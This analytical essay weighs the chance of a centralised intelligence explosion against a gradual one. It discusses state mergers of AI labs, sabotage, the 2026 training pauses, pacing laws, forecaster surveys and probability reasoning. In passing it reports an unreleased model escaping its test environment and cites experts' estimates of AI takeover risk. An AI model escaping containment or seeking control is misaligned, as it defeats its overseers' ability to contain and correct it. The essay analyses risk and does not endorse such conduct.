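
A government could create a single project without any company pulling ahead. The US government, for example, could put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under one command, as it did with many of its physicists during the Second World War. Any intelligence explosion that followed could be centralised even if it unfolded gradually and began from a close race. This possibility is a reason for more confidence in a single winner, because it doesn't require a high r or a long lag.

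Governments would have a motive for such a merger. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They also point out that badly designed rules might let a government slow every company except one it favours. That would concentrate the industry without a formal merger.

States could also set up a joint project with shared control. It would count as one project under the rule used so far, but it would not make any single state dominant.

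Rivals also have a motive to interfere. Chan and colleagues expect that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke threats or pre-emptive action. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a strategy based on such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance would sabotage the rival's AI projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to get far ahead.

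Sabotage can prevent a single winner only if it comes in time. In the worked example, the leader's advantage grows from twofold to ninefold in three and a half months, so a government that needed six months to understand the danger and agree on a response would be too late. Satellites can detect a very large data centre, but not whether the AIs inside are answering customers' questions or designing their successors.

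The leader can also use sabotage, and may be better at it. In month 4, a strike that set the leader back four months would erase its lead, while the same strike on the follower would double it. The possibility of sabotage therefore makes a peaceful, uninterrupted explosion less likely, but we can't infer from it who would win.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 two of the leading ones did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company said this pause had "a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

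Trailing Anthropic can't have been ruinous for its rivals. OpenAI matched Anthropic's best score in November, and thezvi's *AI #196* lists OpenAI's new Astra and Sol models and Google's new Gemini Neon among that month's releases.

Anthropic postponed the start of its next large pretraining run from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues, and the delay could grow if security doesn't improve enough. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay.

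Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check the original date. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding the model back.

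These decisions are evidence that a leader does not always press its advantage. In the worked example, if the leader paused for six weeks while the follower kept working, its lead would shrink from four months to two and a half. Its advantage on reaching 16 would be 6 times instead of 9. A leader only ten days ahead would lose first place with the same pause. Each company therefore has a strong reason not to pause alone, and that reason gets stronger as research accelerates.

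### Two essays on pacing, and Washington's answer

Amodei's answer to this problem is coordination. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators who work inside each company;
- common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries;
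- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with checks on compliance.

He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI safer. He also wanted coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law. He still called a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The proposal that matters most for leads is a waiting period, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for work on safety. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

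Such a rule would limit how far a leader could get ahead. Suppose each new model doubles capability and the wait keeps doublings at least two months apart. A follower four months behind could then be at most two doublings behind, so the leader could be at most 4 times as capable. With three months between doublings, the limit would be about 2.5 times. The rule would not hold the lead to these limits if single models brought much larger gains, or if a company used the forbidden model anyway and called the work safety research.

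Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations might separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI made a similar complaint about the proposed law, saying that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

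On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed people. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) quotes them as wanting an industry in which many companies can succeed, rather than a race with one winner. This is easy to favour in a close race, so it would be stronger evidence if a company with a large lead acted on it.

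President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The US government has accepted some milder measures. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, favours steps like the embedded evaluators, and the US and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

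Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill, introduced in September, would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Common Dreams also reports criticism from Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says he will make strong legislation one of his priorities. At the start of December, both the ban and the waiting period were still proposals.

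These policies don't all make a single winner less likely. A waiting period would shrink the leader's advantage over other companies that obey it. But Amodei would combine it with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, which would help keep the United States ahead. His plan could therefore be seen as evidence against centralisation among companies but for centralisation among states.

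In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi describes the signatories of an open letter on pacing as mostly content with progress that would be very fast by historical standards, and as wanting to avoid only the most extreme acceleration. If they succeeded, an intelligence explosion might still happen, but not at the speeds that make a short lead overwhelming.

### How much depends on speed and size

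The worked example assumes a very fast explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the equation for software progress, with b at 0.5, this requires an r of 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from published papers ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and their estimate from OpenAI's spending was just below 1. The next table changes only r, keeping the four-month lag and the four-month first doubling. Here capability means software efficiency.

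| r | Leader's advantage after a 16-fold gain | Leader's advantage after a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 1.9 | 4.3 times | 77 times |
| 3 | 9 times | About 500 times |

If r is 1 or less, the capability advantage from a fixed time lead never grows. At r = 1.2, software can improve a thousandfold and leave the leader only 3.5 times ahead, which four followers working together might match. At r = 1.9, the advantage is still modest after four doublings but enormous after ten. So a four-month lead looks like dominance only if progress accelerates rapidly and software has a great deal of room to improve. Even the largest figures in the table shrink if progress has a speed limit. If every doubling takes at least a month, a leader four months ahead can never be more than 16 times as capable as a follower.

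Someone who expects an r of about 1.2 would therefore need to base any confidence in a single winner mainly on other events, such as a government merger, a coup or a successful early attack. An r near 2 and a thousandfold gain are much better grounds for that confidence. But the leader would take about fourteen months to make that gain, and its rivals and several governments could still interfere for most of that time.

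## Surveys, forecasts and stated probabilities

Nobody can yet measure r well or say how long an attack on a rival would take, so we might instead ask what well-informed people believe. They have published many estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, fewer of how fast progress would then be, and hardly any of whether one project would keep the gains.

### What researchers thought of the argument

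In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In this argument, AI systems come to do nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including in AI. This loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of those who answered, 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023 gave the argument a roughly even chance or better.

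| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 23% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 81–100% | 9% |

At most 9% of these researchers were nearly certain that progress would accelerate once AI did the research. AI Impacts did not ask them how many projects would share the gains. They also answered before AI agents did much research, so their answers are poor evidence of what they think now.

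Answers to the 2023 survey also depended heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast put the chance at 50% by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Since such similar questions can get such different answers, we shouldn't read much into the difference between 51% and 54%.

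### Arrival dates and the speed of what follows

Most forecasting questions are only about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The definition of AGI was demanding, since the AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

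In July 2026, the median date forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Neither forecast covers how fast AI would improve afterwards.

The blogger Scott Alexander separates the two questions in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long the next steps would take.

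| Time after AGI until AI | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Could fit a century of technological progress into one year, if it controlled labs and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The second row describes something at least as dramatic as an intelligence explosion. Alexander gives it only a 75% chance of becoming possible within fifty years of AGI, and calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He writes that with far more AI talent than compute, progress might fizzle out or "go vertical". In the future he considers most likely, superintelligence begins in AI companies' labs but spreads very quickly, so even a very fast explosion might not leave one project in control.

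### The revisions of November 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion that reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had already moved his median for the explosion from 2027 to 2028 by then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2035 over the rest of that year. In December the group released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one.

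The forecasts then moved back towards earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly and wrote that better models and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident".

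METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later and calculated that AI progress there must be 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

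If METR's estimate is right, the group had become more confident in a model just before the evidence contradicted it. That is a good reason to doubt any narrow range of dates, including the new one. However, the estimate may be too high, and events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

The forecasters in the November update give a probability of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which is less certain than the update's headline that the explosion "Looks Like" it will happen in 2027. Their forecast of a superhuman researcher also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already paused or delayed some training, so the probability of one without that assumption must be lower.

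Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2018 for a comparatively gradual takeoff, also sounded much more worried. In lectures that month (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower, and said any number was a subjective opinion because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar cases to derive one from.

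*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel, the interviewer, as saying that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. In 2023 Christiano told Patel that AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, had about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The milestones differ, but his expected dates have clearly moved much closer. His takeover forecast covers people losing control to any number of AI systems, so it is not a forecast of a single winner.

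Others who took METR's report seriously changed their views less. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shifted a lot towards expecting full automation sooner, and moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He thought an explosion was now more likely but "far from inevitable", because a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold progress back.

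### Who is nearly certain?

Some people have been certain of a technological transformation. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls them "strong transformationalists". They include the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who declared in 1983 that a technological singularity was inevitable, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calls it humanity's "destiny" and expects it in the mid-2040s. But Kurzweil imagines human and machine intelligence merging and spreading through the universe, with no single project in control.

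None of the forecasters discussed here gives a centralised explosion a probability of 95% or more. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated local takeoff mainly in terms of mechanisms and precedents, not percentages. Hanson clearly thought it improbable and Yudkowsky expected it, but expecting it is consistent with a probability of 70% as well as 99%.

One of the few explicit probabilities for concentration comes from a forum commenter who put the chance of a "unipolar" takeoff at more than 50% but less than 90%. He meant a takeoff in which either one AI, or a group of copies, is far enough ahead of the rest, or the leading AIs have such similar values that they wouldn't seriously fail to cooperate. Another commenter replied that he would count AIs as separate actors whenever their values differed more than trivially. The first agreed that, on that definition, a takeoff with several actors was more likely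 than not.

People can be very worried about an intelligence explosion without expecting it to stay within one project. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, for example, China steals the leading American AI and stays nearly level. In the project's November update, Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher developed in the near future, and perhaps the trained model too, though it may still fall behind after such a theft.

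### Forecasters' records

People who expect an explosion can fairly point out that forecasters have lately been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

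METR's findings surprised specialists. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The distant dates from general surveys therefore deserve less weight. But whether forecasters underestimated progress depends partly on how one measures it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares influential forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated progress on test scores while overestimating progress on useful work over the same months.

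Past errors about the pace of progress are also weak evidence about who will end up ahead. Automation that comes sooner than forecasters expect might even make a single winner less likely, if several companies are close together now and would have drifted apart later.

### Shared evidence and the limits of expertise

When several experts become alarmed in the same month, they may all be reacting to the same evidence, which should be counted only once. Suppose five people start at even odds, read the same report and double their odds, which takes each of them to 67%. Someone else who started at even odds and counted all five doublings would reach 32 to 1, or 97%, even though the report supports only one doubling.

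METR's report prompted most of the revisions of November 2026, so they were not independent. Anthropic had removed much of the report's key evidence. The AI Futures Project used several methods, which gave central dates for a superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods relied on measurements or staff opinions from inside Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual or its figures are wrong, several of the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

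The forecasters also influence one another. Alexander volunteered on *AI 2027* and says he mostly defers to the group's current timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the field a "small world" and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. Ten worried forecasters from this group therefore provide much less evidence than ten people who reached the same view separately. They could still be right, and talking to one another may help them correct mistakes.

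Surveys can have a similar problem, because people who think AGI is important are more likely to answer questions about it. Fisher and Severini examined the surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. In the more recent one, only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. AI Impacts drew on a much broader group, but only about 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part.

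Fisher and Severini also doubt that technical expertise can settle the matter. They argue that knowing how today's AI works doesn't tell anyone what a hypothetical AGI would be like. They think people disagree mainly because they hold different beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress tends to accelerate or level off. They find the same weakness among sceptics. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who fits S-shaped curves to many trends, once expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

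They are right that predicting concentration requires knowing how governments or rival companies would respond to an explosion, which an excellent engineer may not know. But they understate how open the disagreement is to evidence. Researchers can measure whether AI shortens experiments and how much a shortage of chips slows them down. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts because of a measurement, which suggests its members were not only expressing a philosophy of history.

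### What disagreement implies

Suppose Alice judges from her own reading of the evidence that a centralised explosion is 99% likely, while Ben, who knows as much as she does, thinks it is 50% likely. If Alice has no particular reason to think the mistake is Ben's, she should give his view some weight. If she takes a weighted average of the two probabilities, giving his view more than about 8% of the weight lowers her credence below 95%, and giving both views equal weight lowers it to about 75%.

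Near-certainty therefore requires Alice to dismiss Ben's view almost completely. That can be reasonable if Ben hasn't seen some important evidence, or if he is using a different definition, in which case they don't really disagree. Alice can also largely discount experts who have repeatedly underestimated AI. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, though he was right that continents move.

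Alice would find it harder to dismiss people like Davidson, Alexander and Lifland. They take the possibility of an explosion seriously, follow the evidence closely and have often changed their minds, yet they still have a lot of doubt about when an explosion would come or whether progress would keep accelerating. She would need to know something they don't, or show that they have misread the evidence. She would also have to explain why she is confident that there would be a single winner, a question on which they have published far less.

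Disagreement among informed people doesn't show that the probability is 50%, or that the truth lies halfway between two camps. If their estimates ran from 60% to 90%, a credence of 80% would be sensible. Disagreement doesn't support the sceptics either, since someone who is 99% sure that a centralised explosion will never happen has to dismiss as many informed people as Alice does.

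## From the evidence to a degree of confidence

Someone who gives each part of the prediction a probability of 95% should be only about 86% sure of the whole. Automation, acceleration and concentration all have to happen, so the probability of a centralised intelligence explosion is a product:

P(automation) × P(acceleration, given automation) × P(concentration, given both)

| Automation | Acceleration | Concentration | All three |
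|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.857 |
| 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three probabilities. The second row shows that near-certainty allows each step only about a one-in-sixty chance of failure, if the steps are equally likely. The probabilities in the third row reflect the strength of the evidence, which is greatest for automation and least for concentration.

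Around 2010, the physicist Michael Nielsen did a similar calculation in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He multiplied the probabilities of three steps: human-level AI within a century, rapid self-improvement, and a complete transformation of the world. He thought a reasonable person could put each of the first two anywhere from 10% to 90%, and the third from 20% to 90%, which gives a product between 0.2% and about 73%. He argued that more extreme numbers would imply a deep understanding of intelligence that nobody had. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were 100% certain of a word's spelling were right only 80% of the time.

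Nielsen caps each of the three probabilities at 0.9, so their product can't exceed 0.73, which rules out near-certainty before anyone looks at the evidence. A reader suggested that adding a step would lower the result, and Nielsen replied that the equation holds however the steps are split. The reader answered that splitting the third step in two, and giving each half the original range of 0.2–0.9, would change the range for the whole step to 0.04–0.81, even though the facts would be the same. Nielsen was right that the equation still holds, but the limits on the probabilities have to change with each split.

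### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and thought Trump had at best an even chance of passing each one. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

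Silver probably pictured the weak candidate of 2015 facing the last two stages, rather than a candidate who had just passed four. He also treated all the stages as necessary, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid the sixth, a fight at the party convention. And people are reluctant to give any single stage a probability near 1, so a sceptic can lower the combined probability by listing more stages. Arbital notes that the markets' 75% implied roughly 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other, estimates that many people would have called overconfident.

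Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way. That goes too far, because people who refuse to multiply can easily believe a long story just because each part sounds plausible. But the errors he describes are easy to make, even for someone who knows about them. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would cause human extinction. He said he had conditioned each stage on the ones before. Harms replied that saying this doesn't guarantee he had done it, and that the five stages left out other routes to disaster.

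Harms also showed that multiplying many probabilities together can make a disaster look likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year, which may sound like a cautious guess, it has a 63% chance of dying out within a hundred years.

The three-part prediction avoids some of these problems. It has few steps, and a centralised intelligence explosion requires all of them by definition. But someone could still estimate the probability of concentration without assuming that acceleration has happened, or overlook ways for either to happen.

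### Dependence and a second route

Suppose, again for illustration, that two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI research has steep returns, so progress accelerates sharply and a short lead soon becomes a large advantage. In the other, returns are shallow.

| Step | Steep returns | Shallow returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Acceleration, given automation | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
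| Concentration, given both | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The correct answer is 0.49. Multiplying the three averages gives only 0.43 because it ignores that acceleration is evidence of steep returns. Someone who saw AI research become automated and then accelerate should raise their probability of the steep world from 50% to 62%, and of concentration from 60% to 67%.

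Stronger dependence would raise the total further. If the steep world made all three steps certain and the averages stayed the same, the total would be 0.55. It could not exceed 0.6, the average for concentration, because multiplying by the other probabilities can only lower that number.

A second route to centralisation, in which a government merges the leading projects, would raise the total more. The table counts only cases in which one project pulls ahead of its rivals. In the example, acceleration happens without any project pulling ahead 24% of the time. If a government merged the projects early enough in half of those cases, the total would rise from 49% to 61%.

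In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky gave three reasons to expect a sudden takeoff: computers would be doing the research that improves computers, a small change in brain design had made humans far more powerful than chimpanzees, and an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. He thought any one of these could be enough to cause a takeoff, even if the other two were wrong. If each had an independent 60% chance of being enough, there would be a 94% chance that at least one was.

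*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011) points out that separate routes can share a hidden requirement, just as every reason to go shopping depends on the supermarket being open. If all three routes to a takeoff work only if AIs don't need many slow experiments, and that is 80% likely, the 94% falls to 75%.

Near-certainty requires much higher inputs, for example 99% for automation, 98% for acceleration, a 90% chance that one project then pulls ahead, and an 80% chance that a government merges the leading projects if none does. The last two make concentration 98% likely, so the overall probability is just over 95%. The figure for automation is reasonable in a forecast without a date. The figure for acceleration would need good evidence that r is well above 1 and that a shortage of chips for experiments won't matter much. The last two figures require confident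 predictions about how companies and governments would behave in a situation that none of them has faced.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even an argument with very high inputs gives only the probability of its conclusion if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two cases with a standard formula:

P(event) = P(event, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event, if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

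Suppose the probability of a centralised explosion is 99% if a particular argument is sound and 50% if it is unsound, and there is a 10% chance that it is unsound. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 94%. This lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to about 16 to 1. For the overall probability to be at least 95%, the chance that the argument is unsound would have to be below about 8%.

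Under the same assumptions, a credence of 80% would fall only to 77%. Possible mistakes in the argument are therefore a good reason to distrust a credence of 99%, but a poor reason to abandon one of 80%.

A 10% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. In a growth model of AI research, the theory is an equation that economists developed for much slower growth. The model includes choices such as how much weight to give compute. If the theory and the model each have a 95% chance of being good enough, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has an 89% chance of being sound. A 1% chance of a calculation error is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies suggesting that staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses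 wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on the arithmetic.

Scott Alexander argues in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) that doubt about an argument should move us back towards the probability we would give without it, even if a flawed argument is as likely to give too low a number as too high a one. Before seeing any evidence, he would give an election candidate about a 50% chance of winning. If a model then gives the candidate 999,999,999 chances in a billion, he moves away from 50% only as far as he trusts the model. The starting point for a centralised explosion is disputed, because it depends on which precedents one counts and who bears the burden of proof. Starting at 20% would lower the result in the example to 91%, and starting at 80% would raise it to 97%.

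The American election of 2016 tested this. Just before the vote, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* explained why its model gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. It also said that a more cautious assumption would lower this to about 95%, and that probabilities above 90% are hard to estimate. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had been giving her 60–70%. Clinton lost, which was at least 15 times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's numbers as on the Consortium's main estimate. One result can't prove a forecast wrong, but the more cautious assumption alone had more than doubled the estimated chance that she would lose.

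Independent arguments can restore some of the lost confidence. If two independent arguments each gave 99% and each had a 10% chance of being unsound, there would be only a 1% chance that both were unsound, and the overall confidence would be 98.5%. But the arguments for a centralised explosion overlap heavily. Many of them use the same growth equation or the same data from inside Anthropic, so a mistake in either would affect several arguments.

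Disagreement among informed people is another sign that an argument may have a flaw its author can't see. *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests that people keep two separate estimates, such as 80% "by my lights" and 60% after allowing for what their peers think.

### Whether every path converges

The best case for near-certainty avoids most of these problems by leaving out the date and the details. On this view, intelligence is so useful that people will keep trying to build more of it, and a chip shortage, a failed method or a twenty-year ban would only delay them. Several AI powers might coexist for a while, but eventually one would find a way to improve much faster than the others. If the chance of this is at least 5% every year, the chance that it happens within 59 years is at least 95%.

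Yudkowsky made part of this case in his 2008 post, where he reasoned that an AI that explodes at all would probably take either less than a week or more than a century, because the range between the two is narrow when measured in computer operations. He argued that if it took more than a century, a faster AI would overtake it. A reader commented under MinibearRex's 2012 repost that the reasoning up to this point supports only "less than a week or more than a century", so anyone who predicts less than a week needs further evidence. Under the original post, another reader complained that Yudkowsky kept giving arguments that FOOM was possible as though they proved it inevitable.

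Fast AIs could plausibly overtake slow ones, but only if the slow ones leave them an opportunity to do so. If thousands of organisations had been using advanced AI for decades, a newcomer that improved quickly would face well-defended rivals that could study and copy it. The newcomer would be in a much weaker position than the first fast-improving AI in a world like ours.

A larger problem is that a different lasting outcome could come first. Suppose that each year there is a 4% chance of a centralised explosion, a 1% chance of an explosion whose gains spread, and a 1% chance of something that permanently prevents either. One of the three will eventually happen, but the chance that the centralised explosion comes first is only 4 in 6, or 67%, and allowing more time can't raise it above that. For the chance to reach 95%, a centralised explosion must be at least 19 times as likely each year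 as the other two outcomes combined.

One of several AI powers might defeat or buy out the rest, but that possibility supports confidence only in a single eventual ruler, not in a centralised intelligence explosion.

The chance that people restrain AI development also deserves more than a very small probability. Even some of the people most worried about superintelligence think restraint is possible. Harms says his institute's greatest hope is a global ban that gives safety research time to catch up. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the outcome of building superintelligence with modern methods is "an easy call", but doesn't think it is an easy call whether people will build it soon. To prevent a centralised explosion, a ban would only have to last until the conditions for a single winner had gone, for example because many countries had comparable chips and good defences, or because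 governments had agreed to develop advanced AI under shared inspection. If governments instead agreed to develop it in one joint project, the ban could lead to centralisation.

The yearly risk may also fall. If a centralised explosion had a 30% chance of happening in the first decade and that chance halved in every later decade, the total chance would never pass 50%.

The convergence argument would therefore justify near-certainty only if every alternative were temporary. Someone would have to show this separately for shared explosions, lasting restraint and the collapse of civilisation.

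### Near-certainty that it will not happen

Denying the prediction with 95% confidence is easier in one respect, because the prediction fails if any one step fails. Someone who gives automation a 90% chance and acceleration 80% must put concentration below about 7% to reach that confidence. That is still a strong claim, since it means being confident that no project will keep a large lead and that no government will merge the leading projects. A sceptic who gives acceleration only 40% can put concentration as high as about 14%.

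In their debate, Hanson put the probability that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Hanson's number is less extreme than it looks, because this event is much narrower than a centralised explosion. It excludes, for example, a large, closely watched company pulling ahead over a year. For the broader prediction, suppose a sceptic has an argument that a centralised explosion has a 1% probability, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the probability would be 20%. The overall probability is then about 3%, so the sceptic could be 95% confident that there won't be a centralised explosion, but not 99%.

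For odds like Vinding's 25 million to 1 against, almost all the remaining probability comes from the chance that the argument is mistaken. The safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a useful comparison. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Some commenters had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. As Alexander recounts, Mangano and a colleague found a possible gap in that reasoning. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the accelerator might stay. They closed the gap with a separate argument about white dwarf stars. The commenters were right that the accelerator was safe, but their argument couldn't support the odds they gave.

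Very low probabilities are sometimes reasonable without much evidence. Someone who buys one of a billion lottery tickets has a one in a billion chance of winning, and doubts about how the lottery works don't favour that ticket over the others. A forecast that a particular small company will dominate the world by a particular month is a little like this. But the prediction that some project will do so at some time covers far more possibilities, so it shouldn't start from such a low probability.

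### Decisions at 60% and at 99%

A 60% chance of a centralised explosion is already enough to justify urgent work on keeping the leading AI systems safe and preventing anyone from seizing power with them. Raising the credence to 99% adds little to the case for that work, but it has a much larger effect on the case for preparing for a world with several AI powers.

Suppose a foundation can pay 100 people to prepare for the two outcomes, with one team for each. Every time a team doubles in size, it adds the same benefit if its outcome occurs. If both outcomes matter equally, the foundation should divide its staff in proportion to how likely each outcome is.

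| Credence in a single winner | Staff preparing for a single winner | Staff preparing for several powers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

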